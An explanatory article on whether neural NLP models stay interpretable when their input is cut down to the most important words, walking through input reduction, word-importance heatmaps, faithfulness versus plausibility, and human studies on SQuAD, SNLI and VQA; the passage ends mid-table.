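# Can a model be accurate and still make sense when its input is cut down to the important words?

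## The question and the three tasks

Neural networks that work with language take in a text, sometimes with a picture, and give an answer. A common way to explain the answer to users is to mark the input words that mattered most. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested whether such words form a short version of the input that is enough for the model and readable for a person, as one would expect. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question and often ended with one or two words that meant nothing to a person, although the model's answer stayed the same.

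Those models did well on uncut questions. Can a model do that and also make sense to a person when its input is cut down to the important words? The answer depends a good deal on what "accurate", "important" and "make sense" mean. We can define these terms using the three tasks in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

### Three tasks

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online, wrote the questions and marked each answer in the passage, so every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage's words. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 in 1899 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla uses the money for his experiments in Colorado Springs instead. The correct answer to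 "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" is the span "Colorado Springs experiments". The model gets no list of choices, so it has to pick from every possible span in the passage, and a passage of 150 words has 11,325.

Natural language inference means judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the SNLI dataset by showing crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and having them write new captions for the same photo. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." A new caption that is definitely true of the photo ("There are animals outdoors") is labeled entailment, one that might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") is labeled neutral, and one that is definitely false ("The pets are sitting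 on a couch") is labeled contradiction. The labels depend on both captions describing the same photo, because otherwise dogs in a field would not rule out pets on a couch.

SNLI has 570,152 such pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more people chose a label, and the official "gold" label is the one with at least three of the five votes. A single person's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, so people sometimes disagree even when they see both sentences in full. The dataset is old, but *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested large language models on its 10,000 development pairs.

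In visual question answering, the model answers questions about a picture instead of a passage. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and had ten people answer every question. A typical question, about a photo of a flower, is "What color is the flower?", and the answer is "yellow". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) later paired most questions with a second, similar picture that had a different answer, so that a model could not do well from the question alone.

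Feng and colleagues cut words only from the question in SQuAD and VQA and from the hypothesis in SNLI. They left the passage, the picture and the premise whole, so a person who tries to answer a cut-down question still has the full passage or picture to look at.

### Confidence and entropy

The last layer of an SNLI model produces a raw score for each of the three labels: contradiction, neutral and entailment. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. For example, scores of 3, 0.5 and −0.4 become probabilities of roughly 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The model's answer is the label with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, so here it answers contradiction with a confidence of 0.90.

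Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the possible answers. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

in units called bits. For 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 this comes to about 0.56 bits. A model that gave 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would still answer "contradiction", but with an entropy of 1.56 bits, which is almost the maximum for three answers (1.58 bits, when each gets a third). Low confidence and high entropy usually go together, though they are different things. The spreads 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 have the same confidence, and entropies of 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

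The other two tasks need small adjustments. Feng and colleagues' SQuAD model assigns separate confidences to the first and last words of the answer and picks the span with the largest product. A span with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. The VQA models that Goyal and colleagues tested spread their probability over the 1,000 or 3,000 most common answers in the training data, so they cannot give any other answer.

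In a well-calibrated model, confidence matches accuracy, so about 80 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8 would be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, so a confidence of 0.8 can't be assumed to mean an 80% chance of being correct. In their leading example, a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a much older and smaller network, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

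### How the answers are scored

For SNLI, accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the model's label matches the gold label. The three labels are about equally common, so random guessing scores about 33%.

SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives credit only for precisely the right words. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. It combines precision (the share of the predicted words that appear in the right answer) with recall (the share of the right answer's words that appear in the prediction):

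F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case where one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the right answer, the shorter one scores zero on exact match. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 2 out of 4, so its F1 is 0.67, which seems fairer. When a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1.

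Ten people answer each VQA question, and because they may disagree, VQA gives partial credit. A model's answer earns n/3 points, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. If two of the ten wrote "yellow", a model that answers "yellow" gets 0.67.

Full-input accuracy is a model's score on uncut test examples, with partial credit where the task allows it. The last column of the table shows this score for the three models that Feng and colleagues used.

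| Task | Stays whole | Gets shorter | Possible answers | Full-input accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | passage | question | any span of the passage | 77.41 |
| SNLI | premise | hypothesis | three labels | 85.71 |
| VQA | picture | question | a fixed list of short answers | 61.61 |

Feng and colleagues label all three figures "accuracy". They score people on SQuAD by F1, and the model's 77.41 is presumably F1 too.

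### What a heatmap claims

A word heatmap colours each word of the input by its importance to the model's answer. The plainest way to measure word importance is to take the word out and see how far the confidence falls:

importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

Both terms measure confidence in the model's original answer, even if the shorter input would change that answer. Suppose a model is 0.80 confident that the flower is yellow. Removing "color" lowers its confidence to 0.30, so "color" has an importance of 0.50. Removing "the" lowers it only to 0.79, so "the" has an importance of 0.01. A negative value would mean that the model was more confident without the word.

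Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists other ways to get the colours. Some use gradients (how fast the output changes as a word's internal representation changes), some fit a simple model to the big model's behaviour around one input, and some average a word's contribution over many combinations of words. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models that write their answers piece by piece.

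Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. If the highlighted words mattered, hiding them should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only them should preserve the answer. Sun gives the usual names for these two checks, comprehensiveness and sufficiency respectively. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, make the first check stricter by requiring that hiding the important words hurt the model's performance more than hiding random ones. They also warn that importance measures often look persuasive but fail such checks.

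The main reason to expect the highlighted words to be enough is the assumption that each word's contribution to the model's score simply adds to the others. If five words add 0.40, 0.35, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 to the score for "yellow", dropping the last three lowers it by only 0.04, so the first two are nearly enough. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They report that much of the field uses it, but they don't endorse it themselves. It holds for a model that takes a weighted sum of its words, but it can fail for others. In a film review that reads "superb, wonderful film", either adjective might be enough for the answer "positive". Removing one alone then changes nothing, so both get an importance near zero, but removing both may well change the answer. The expectation is reasonable, but no one has proved it for neural networks in general.

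That arithmetic doesn't involve a person, but readers bring their own ideas to a highlight. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a second paper from the same year, points out that a reader may take the marked words for a summary the model made before deciding, or for a justification of a decision it had already reached. A heatmap is not necessarily either.

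### Faithful and understandable

It helps to keep two virtues of an explanation apart. Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper defines faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A faithful explanation, then, reports what the answer in fact depended on. An understandable explanation lets a person see why the answer follows, which asks for slightly more than being convincing. (Sun adds a further quality, utility: whether the explanation helps someone do what they set out to do.)

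An explanation can be faithful to a model without being understandable to a reader. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "the", and its answer depends on nothing else. One SNLI pair has the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" [sic]. The model correctly answers "contradiction", which is the gold label. A heatmap that colours only "the" is completely faithful, but it doesn't show readers why the hypothesis contradicts the premise, because that word has nothing to do with the contradiction.

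The same model could instead have a display that colours "Two man" under a hand-written rule for marking words about number and gender. The reader would immediately see that two men is wrong because the premise has a man and a woman. This explanation is understandable but unfaithful, since the model's answer never depended on those words.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see it would learn when to trust the model and do better at their work, although the colours never reflect how the model reached an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because a person who could judge it would already understand the model. They also think that strict, all-or-nothing faithfulness probably can't be achieved, and that it is more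 useful to ask how faithful an explanation is.

Real methods also do better on some measures than others, though the differences are less dramatic. Sun compared three kinds of highlights, and the kind that links phrases from different parts of the input did best on most measures. Even with that kind, she found a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with the words people had marked.

### Two conditions on one model

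The question now comes down to whether a single model can meet two conditions.

(A) The model has high full-input accuracy.

(B) The model gives its original answer on its reduced inputs (the words left when input reduction stops), and a person can reach that answer from those words.

"High" in (A) has no fixed threshold, but a sensible reading is "about as high as a model of the same design with ordinary training". The first half of (B) always holds because the procedure stops before the answer changes, so only the second half is difficult to meet. The same model must meet both conditions. An accurate model paired with a separate program that picks sensible words does not qualify, unless reducing the accurate model's input also leads to those words.

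Either condition is easy to meet alone. Ordinary training is enough for (A), because it raises the probability of the right answer on whole inputs. It does not constrain what the model does with a two-word fragment. The three models in the table were trained this way.

For (B), imagine a crude VQA program that names an object's colour if the question contains "color" and the object's name, and otherwise answers "can't tell". Its reduced input for the flower question is "color flower", and anyone who can see the photo would answer "yellow". For all other questions, every word can be removed, one at a time, and a person given an empty question would also say "can't tell". The program meets (B) but gets nearly everything wrong except questions about colour.

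Simple rules that people can follow have also performed poorly on the real datasets. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested one on SQuAD that finds the sentence sharing the most words and word pairs with the question, then picks an answer from it. It scored 19.7 F1 on the test set, compared with 86.8 for people.

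## Input reduction and what it found

A pale word in a heatmap is one that the model could supposedly have done without. Feng and colleagues tested this by removing the pale words one at a time and rescoring the remaining words after each removal. The words left at the end usually made no sense, even though they should be the ones that a heatmap colours most strongly, and those usually look sensible to people.

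### Scoring the words

Write x for the input sentence, x₁ to xₙ for its words, and y for the model's answer to the whole sentence. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, the importance of the word xᵢ is

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where x₋ᵢ is the sentence without xᵢ. This is the removal measure from the previous section in symbols. Researchers call it leave-one-out.

Leave-one-out is slow because the model has to run once for every word, each time with a different word missing. Cutting an 11-word question down to two words takes 65 runs (11 + 10 + 9 and so on, ending with the 2 runs that show it is time to stop). Feng and colleagues used a faster method based on the gradient. A neural network represents each word by an embedding, a list of often a few hundred numbers. For each of these numbers, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's confidence would rise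 if the number rose a little. Multiplying each number by its rate and adding up the products (the dot product) gives an estimate of the word's importance. For a tiny embedding of 0.5 and −0.2, with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20.

If confidence changed at a constant rate, this sum would exactly equal the drop in confidence from setting every number in the embedding to zero, but real networks are not that regular. Setting an embedding to zero also differs a little from deleting the word, because deletion moves all the later words up one place. The shortcut is faster because one forward pass produces the answer and one backward pass produces the gradients for all the words, so the 11-word question needs about ten pairs of passes instead of 65 runs. Feng and colleagues report that the shortcut chose the same words for removal as full leave-one-out, and they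 used it in all their reductions.

### Removing them

Each round removes the least important word. When a removal changes the model's answer, the procedure restores that word, and the result is the reduced input. On SQuAD, the answer must stay exactly the same span, so even one extra word in the answer counts as a change. The procedure uses the model's own answer, not the correct one, so it works just as well on questions the model gets wrong.

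Input reduction shortens only the question or hypothesis and leaves the passage, picture or premise whole. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) explain in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* that the passage must stay whole because a SQuAD model picks its answer from the passage, and cutting the passage could delete the answer. If the procedure protected the answer's words, it could delete everything else, leaving the model nothing else to choose.

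Always removing the single least important word follows just one path, and a different early choice might have led to a shorter result. Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest reduced inputs they could find, since these might also be the most meaningless. They added beam search, a standard way of following several paths at once. At each step it may remove any of the k least important words, where k is the width of the beam. They set k to 5, because larger values gave similar results at a higher cost, and narrowed the beam as the sentence got shorter:

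width = max(1, min(k, L − 3))

L is the current number of words. When L is eight or more, the width is 5. It is 4 at seven words, 3 at six and 2 at five, and from four words down the search can remove only the least important word. Every removal must still preserve the answer. The search often ends with several reduced inputs of the same length.

Beam search looks for the shortest reduced inputs, so it will probably find stranger ones than simply removing one word at a time would. But Feng and colleagues say that most reduced inputs were already nonsensical without beam search.

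The procedure can also stop when another word could still be removed without changing the answer. Suppose an SNLI model answers "contradiction" and the hypothesis is down to a few words. Removing the least important word leaves contradiction at 0.40 and neutral at 0.45, so the answer changes and the procedure stops. Removing a different word might have left contradiction at 0.38 and the other two labels at 0.31 each. That word is slightly more important, but removing it would not have changed the answer. Longpre and colleagues used a stricter rule and stopped only when removing any remaining word would change the answer.

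Software engineers call this stricter condition "1-minimal". Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied it to the worked examples used in a prompt to show a large language model what to do. Their method, delta debugging, was originally used to search for the smallest input that still triggers a software bug. It splits the text into pieces, tries each piece alone, then tries the text with one piece missing, and moves on to smaller pieces when it can't remove any more. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters without changing the logical content of the output. A 1-minimal text isn't necessarily the shortest possible one, because removing two pieces together may work even when removing either alone does not.

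### How little was left

The table gives the average number of words before and after reduction on the validation sets, which are examples held back from training. All the figures come from Feng and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Words before | Words after | Confidence after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | DrQA | 11.5 | 2.27 | slightly lower |
| SNLI | BiMPM | 7.5 | 1.50 | slightly lower |
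| VQA | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | 6.2 | 2.30 | higher |

About a fifth of the words remained on SQuAD and SNLI, and a little over a third on VQA. In all three tasks, the procedure could often reduce the input to a single word.

The three models date from 2017 and are now of historical interest. Each reads text with an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. DrQA scores the first and last words of an answer separately. BiMPM compares premise and hypothesis in several ways and combines the comparisons into a label. Show, Ask, Attend and Answer uses the question to set how heavily it weighs each region of the picture. Unlike later language models, none of the three learned from large amounts of general text before being trained on its task.

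Longpre and colleagues found almost the same lengths with two models that had general training, so the lack of it does not seem to explain why the reduced questions are so short. On SQuAD, BERT's reduced questions averaged 2.32 words and XLNet's 2.65, compared with 2.04 for DrQA in the same study. On five other question-answering datasets, the averages for BERT and XLNet were between 1.05 and 2.55 words, although the original questions averaged up to 19 words. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of the SQuAD cases. The most common reduced question on SQuAD was empty. In 40% of cases, the model still picked the same span from the passage after every word of the question was removed.

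The pattern also appears outside these tasks. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) applied a variant of the method to a network that turns school arithmetic problems into equations. On problems the network could solve, the method removed an average of 62.3% of the words before the network got the equation wrong. Removing 22 words from one problem left "his number0 each his number1 many", where "number0" and "number1" are placeholders for the actual numbers. The network still produced the right equation, with 99% confidence.

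### From "Broncos" to "did"

The table shows one SQuAD question, with one more word removed on each line. The question is where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. In the passage, the Panthers train at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and each team has its own hotel. The correct answer is "Stanford University". The middle columns show the model's confidence in the first and last words of its answer, and the last column multiplies the two.

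| Question | First word | Last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
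| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first word removed is "Broncos". A person could no longer answer the question, because the passage names two teams and two places to practice. The removal barely affects the model, though. The product rises by about 0.01, so "Broncos" has a slightly negative importance. The next four words removed are "the", "for", "Bowl" and the other "the", and the product stays between 0.80 and 0.85.

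Removing "Where" next lowers the product from 0.84 to 0.20. The size of the drop makes "Where" a very important word, but the model still answers "Stanford University". The stopping rule depends only on which answer ranks highest, and a SQuAD model spreads its probability over thousands of possible spans, so 0.20 can be enough. The model can therefore keep its answer on a reduced input but lose most of its confidence, though on average the loss was small.

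Feng and colleagues point out that an attentive reader could have spotted the problem with "Broncos" from an ordinary heatmap of the full question, where the word would have been pale. They blame the model for this, not the heatmap. Input reduction also finds problems that appear only after a few harmless-looking removals, where a heatmap of the full question would show nothing odd.

Input reduction cuts the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did". The model still answers "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91. But the word "did" gives no reason to choose the experiments over the lighting system that Astor meant to fund.

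There is a simple way to see how odd this is. Each word's importance is the confidence just before its removal minus the confidence just after, so if we add up the importances of all the removed words, everything in between cancels:

sum of importances = confidence on the whole input − confidence on the reduced input

For the Tesla question, this comes to 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. The removed words, including "Tesla", "spend" and "money", had negative importance as a group, even though they make it a question about Tesla's spending.

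Input reduction cuts the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The model still predicts "contradiction", though its confidence falls from 0.977 to 0.706. The premise also describes people dancing in the street, so a person who saw only "dancing" as the hypothesis would have more reason to choose entailment.

In VQA, "What color is the flower?" becomes "flower?", and the model still answers "yellow". In the figure that introduces the reduced inputs, the model's confidence falls from 0.827 to 0.819. For the same example in a later figure, which compares models before and after retraining, it rises from 0.847 to 0.918. In both figures the model did not need the word "color", although without it the question could just as well be about the kind of flower.

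Some reduced inputs make more sense than these. For a picture of a man riding an elephant, the question "what is the man riding" becomes "man riding", which is enough for anyone who can see the picture. When the premise describes a man in a black shirt and the hypothesis says his shirt is blue, the reduced hypothesis is "blue", and a person could at least guess at a contradiction. A few examples can't show how common such cases are, so Feng and colleagues also gave reduced inputs to crowd workers, who did much worse on most of them than on the originals.

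### Why the accuracy stays the same

Models score exactly as well on their reduced inputs as on the full ones. Longpre and colleagues found that BERT had an F1 of 87.74 both on 2,000 SQuAD questions and on its own reduced versions of them.

Input reduction rejects any removal that changes the model's answer, so accuracy on the reduced inputs has to match accuracy on the full inputs. This would be true of any model, good or bad, so the matching scores are not a discovery about BERT.

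The existence of a short fragment with the same answer is less impressive than it may seem, because an 11-word question has 2,047 shorter versions, counting the empty one, and the procedure can search for one that works. Imagine an SNLI classifier that assigns one of the three labels at random to every possible string of words. For a seven-word hypothesis, the chance that at least one of its single words gets the same label as the whole hypothesis is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or about 94%. Input reduction is harder to satisfy, since the answer must stay the same at every step. But the example shows that a classifier with no understanding can keep its answers on very short inputs if a procedure is allowed to pick those inputs.

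Longpre and colleagues also shortened the same questions by removing words at random until each was as short as BERT's reduced version. BERT scored 26.42 on these, which is far below 87.74 and closer to what it can usually do with a question of two or three words. The scores differ because input reduction chooses words based on the model's own answer.

The stopping rule does not guarantee any particular length or confidence, so those results are informative. The procedure could have stopped at eight words, or the model's confidence could have fallen steadily as the question lost its meaning, but in most cases neither happened. Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence on inputs unlike anything in training.

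### A heatmap that moves

The words that survive input reduction often differ from the words that a heatmap marks on the full question, even when both use the same formula. This happens because input reduction rescores the remaining words after each removal, as another SQuAD example shows.

In the passage, Death Wish Coffee beats nine other companies in a contest sponsored by the software brand QuickBooks and wins a free commercial. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Feng and colleagues scored the question's words with full leave-one-out at each step.

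The procedure first removes "contest", leaving "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?" In this question, "advertisement" is the most important word and "QuickBooks" is the least important, so the procedure removes "QuickBooks". That makes "advertisement" the least important word, and it is removed next. The procedure then removes "company", "free", the question mark, "to", "due" and "won", in that order, which reduces the input to "What".

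A heatmap of the second step would colour "advertisement" most strongly, and a reader would assume that the answer depended on that word. After "QuickBooks" is removed, the same formula ranks "advertisement" as the least important word, even though the removal hardly changed the model's confidence.

As an invented example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 with both words present, 0.89 without "QuickBooks", 0.60 without "advertisement" and 0.88 without either. At first, "QuickBooks" has an importance of 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01 and "advertisement" has an importance of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Once "QuickBooks" is removed, the importance of "advertisement" falls to 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01.

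Feng and colleagues call the effect of a small input change on the model's output first-order sensitivity, and its effect on the importance scores second-order sensitivity. With the invented numbers, removing "QuickBooks" changes the output by 0.01 and the importance of "advertisement" by 0.29. When the first number is small and the second is large, the heatmap changes even though the output barely does. In a model that adds up a contribution from each word, the second number would always be zero, because a word would contribute the same amount whatever stood next to it. Most neural networks combine words in more complicated ways. Gradient-based importance scores have the same problem, because the gradient describes how the confidence changes close to the present input, and every removal produces a new input with its own gradient.

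Heatmaps for images can change in a similar way. Feng and colleagues cite Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), who altered images so that the heatmap changed but the classifier's answer did not. Ghorbani and colleagues had to search for such alterations, whereas input reduction changes the heatmap just by removing the word that seems to matter least.

The result therefore depends on the order in which words are removed, so whether "advertisement" survives depends on whether "QuickBooks" goes before it. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), which studied programs that grade essays, avoided this by scoring the words once and then deleting them from the bottom of a fixed list. With a quarter of the words gone, the score from a grader built on BERT stayed within 95% of its original level. A fixed list keeps the words that looked important in the full text, but it cannot account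 for how they depend on each other. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) kept the repeated scoring but replaced each unimportant word with a blank instead of deleting it, so the other words stayed in their places.

Path dependence also limits what a reduced input can explain. The model keeps its answer to the QuickBooks question when only "What" is left, but it may not have relied on "What" when it had the whole question. The importance scores from the second step suggest that it relied a good deal on "advertisement".

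### The same method as an explanation

Feng and colleagues used input reduction to expose faults in a model, and two software toolkits, AllenNLP and TextAttack, class it as an attack. AllenNLP's version follows the paper closely, with a default beam width of 3. TextAttack's version doesn't remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "did". Because its reduced inputs keep these words even when the model doesn't need them, they aren't comparable with the ones above.

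Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019), in *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, trusted the method more, using it to explain their models' answers. The task was to judge a review's opinion of one particular thing. In "I love their dumplings", for instance, the opinion of the dumplings is positive. They compared a standard BERT model with versions trained on many more restaurant or laptop reviews. They used the 2018 paper's importance formula but never removed the words for the thing under review.

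Many of the results look like real explanations. Standard BERT classified the complaint "The staff should be a bit more friendly" as positive, and its reduced input was just "staff" and "friendly". The restaurant version correctly classified it as negative and kept "should". Another review describes an excellent sauce that comes "with dabs of real mozzarella". The correct label for the mozzarella is neutral, but all three models labeled it positive and kept the word "excellent". They seem to have applied the praise for the sauce to the mozzarella.

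Other reduced inputs are less informative. A third review complains that the sangria is watered down. Standard BERT classified it as positive and the restaurant version classified it as negative, but both kept the same word, "watered", so the reduced input does not show why their predictions differed.

Rietzler and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if a model's confidence is meaningful on unseen inputs. They judged that it was, because most of the reduced inputs they discuss can be interpreted meaningfully. But that shows only that the words look sensible to people, which is evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, while the question was about faithfulness.

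The task probably helped, because one word such as "excellent" can express an opinion, whereas a question usually needs several words to ask about anything in particular. The protected words also kept the subject of the review in the input, while the Broncos question lost its subject at the first step. However, sentiment analysis is not a safe case in general. Feng and colleagues also tried input reduction on it, without protecting any words, and report results similar to those on their three main tasks.

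## When a person can understand a cut-down input

Someone who has just read "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" can understand a fragment like "spend money" because they remember the rest. A fair test needs people who have never seen the full question. Feng and colleagues ran such a test with crowd workers, and also asked whether they preferred the reduced inputs to random cuts of the same length. They used length as a rougher check that needs no people, since very short inputs are more likely to be nonsense. Human accuracy, preference and length are each misleading for some inputs.

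### What people could still answer

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of workers answered the original inputs and another answered the reduced ones. The model's own score would be 100 on both versions. The last column of the table shows how often workers preferred the reduced input to one cut at random.

| Task | Original input | Reduced input | Preferred to random |
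|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

People's scores fell by about 49 points on SQuAD and on entailment, and by about 36 on VQA. On these tasks, most reduced inputs clearly fail condition (B), which requires that a person can reach the model's answer from the remaining words. But scores fell by only 16 points on contradiction and by less than 3 on neutral.

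The neutral score had less room to fall, since people got only 55.40 even with the whole hypothesis. "Neutral" is also the natural answer for someone who is confused, because they can say little more about a fragment with no clear meaning than that it might be true. A worker who chose "neutral" for that reason would be marked correct on every neutral pair without having understood any of them.

People who guess among three labels may favor some over others, so they won't necessarily score 33% on each. A worker who ignores the text and answers "neutral" half the time, "contradiction" 30% of the time and "entailment" 20% of the time will score about 50, 30 and 20 on the three kinds of pair. Whatever the proportions, the three scores of someone who ignores the text add up to 100. The workers' scores on the reduced inputs add up to 140.92, so they got some information from the fragments. Their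 scores on the original inputs add up to 208.00, so they kept a little over a third of their advantage over guessing when the inputs were cut down.

Most of the meaning that survived the cuts is probably in the contradictions, because a single word can clash with a premise. One premise describes a man in a white shirt who has his mouth open and is adjusting dials. Its hypothesis, "a man is sleeping", is cut to "sleeping", and a person can still see that this doesn't fit. Entailment is harder to recognise from so few words. After the premise "trucks racing", the hypothesis "there are vehicles" becomes "are", which gives a reader nothing to confirm. The entailment score of 27.66 is lower than random guessing would give, perhaps because confused workers tended to choose one of the other two labels.

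### Right answers without understanding

Human accuracy includes lucky guesses. The VQA question "are the giants playing" becomes "are", and the correct answer is "yes". A person who sees only "are" can tell that the answer is probably yes or no, and may well pick the right one. In SQuAD, "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" becomes "Where". The passage mentions Langley and Cape Canaveral, but it also describes how NASA chose a site in Houston, so a reader might reasonably guess "Houston" and be right without knowing what the question was about.

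Correct labels can be much easier to produce than correct explanations. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained one network to label SNLI pairs and another to write explanations, giving both only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test examples, the labelling network got 66 labels right, but only 6.83 of the explanations were correct, counting partial credit.

People can also predict accurately without understanding why their predictions are right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve came with a heatmap, and its label depended on whether it had a peak or a valley in one particular region. People practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. The 51 people whose heatmaps marked exactly the right region averaged 69% correct, compared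 with 50% for guessing, but only 14 of them could say what the labels depended on. Across the study, some people predicted well while describing the wrong pattern. The task used curves so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. People already know a great deal about words, so correct predictions without an understanding of the AI are probably more common with text.

It would help to add a second question to the test. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), evaluators first guessed whether a partly hidden review was positive or negative, then said whether the visible text was enough to decide. The guess should come first, because people who can say "not enough" at the start will tend to do so to save time. The worker who answered "yes" to "are" could then admit to guessing.

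### Preferred to a random cut

For the preference test, Feng and colleagues removed words at random from each original until it was as short as the reduced input. Workers saw the original with both short versions and chose the short version they preferred. A result of 50% means that workers chose the reduced input as often as the random one. This could happen if both versions made sense, if neither did, or if half the reduced inputs were much better than the random versions and half were much worse.

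If each percentage came from 200 independent choices, chance alone would usually put it between 43% and 57%. Feng and colleagues don't report how many choices they collected, so this is only a rough guide. By that standard, people clearly preferred the reduced inputs only on VQA. On entailment they leaned slightly towards the random cuts, so the words supposedly most important to the model's prediction seemed, if anything, worse than words picked at random.

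People's preference for reduced inputs over random cuts did not match their accuracy on them. They preferred the reduced VQA questions but answered only 40.60% of them correctly, whereas they had no preference on contradictions and got 60.60% right.

This is possible because the preference test only compares the reduced input with a random cut, which may be good or bad. A random one-word cut of "A man is sleeping" is "sleeping" a quarter of the time, the same as the reduced input. In a long question, a random pair of words is usually useless, so a reduced input can beat it without being answerable. The workers could also see the original, so some of them may have chosen the version that resembled it more, whether or not they could have answered the question from that version.

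### Is shorter better for people?

Length is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a person can understand a particular input. "What is the United States at risk for because of the recession of 2008?" becomes "is the risk the", which is less useful to a person than the single word "sleeping". The Broncos question from the previous section has nine words, and there are 126 ways to keep four of them. These include "Where did Broncos practice" and "for the Super Bowl", but only the first is still a clear question.

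After Feng and colleagues retrained their models, the reduced SQuAD questions got longer and people's average score on them rose to 51.61. But people can usually do better with more words, however those words are chosen, so testing whether length alone explains the rise requires a comparison with questions cut at random to the same length.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, ran that comparison on movie reviews. A rationale is a piece of the input that supports the answer. Many researchers had built models to find the shortest rationale that still gave the right label, assuming that short ones are easier to understand. Shen and colleagues built LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model, in which one part picks words and another answers from those words alone. It can be set to pick any share of the text.

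They took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and made rationales containing 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of each review. For each length, they also made random selections with about the same number of words and separate pieces. Workers saw only the selected words, with dots of random length in the gaps to hide the review's length. They guessed whether the review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. No worker saw the same review twice, so nobody could piece one together from different selections. 110 workers completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments, each covering five reviews.

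At 10%, people guessed correctly 61% of the time from the model's rationales and 63% from random words. A coin flip would give 50%. The table shows their F1 scores on the negative reviews. F1 combines precision, the share of "negative" guesses that were right, and recall, the share of negative reviews that people identified.

| Share of the review shown | Model's rationale | Random words |
|---|---|---|
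| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
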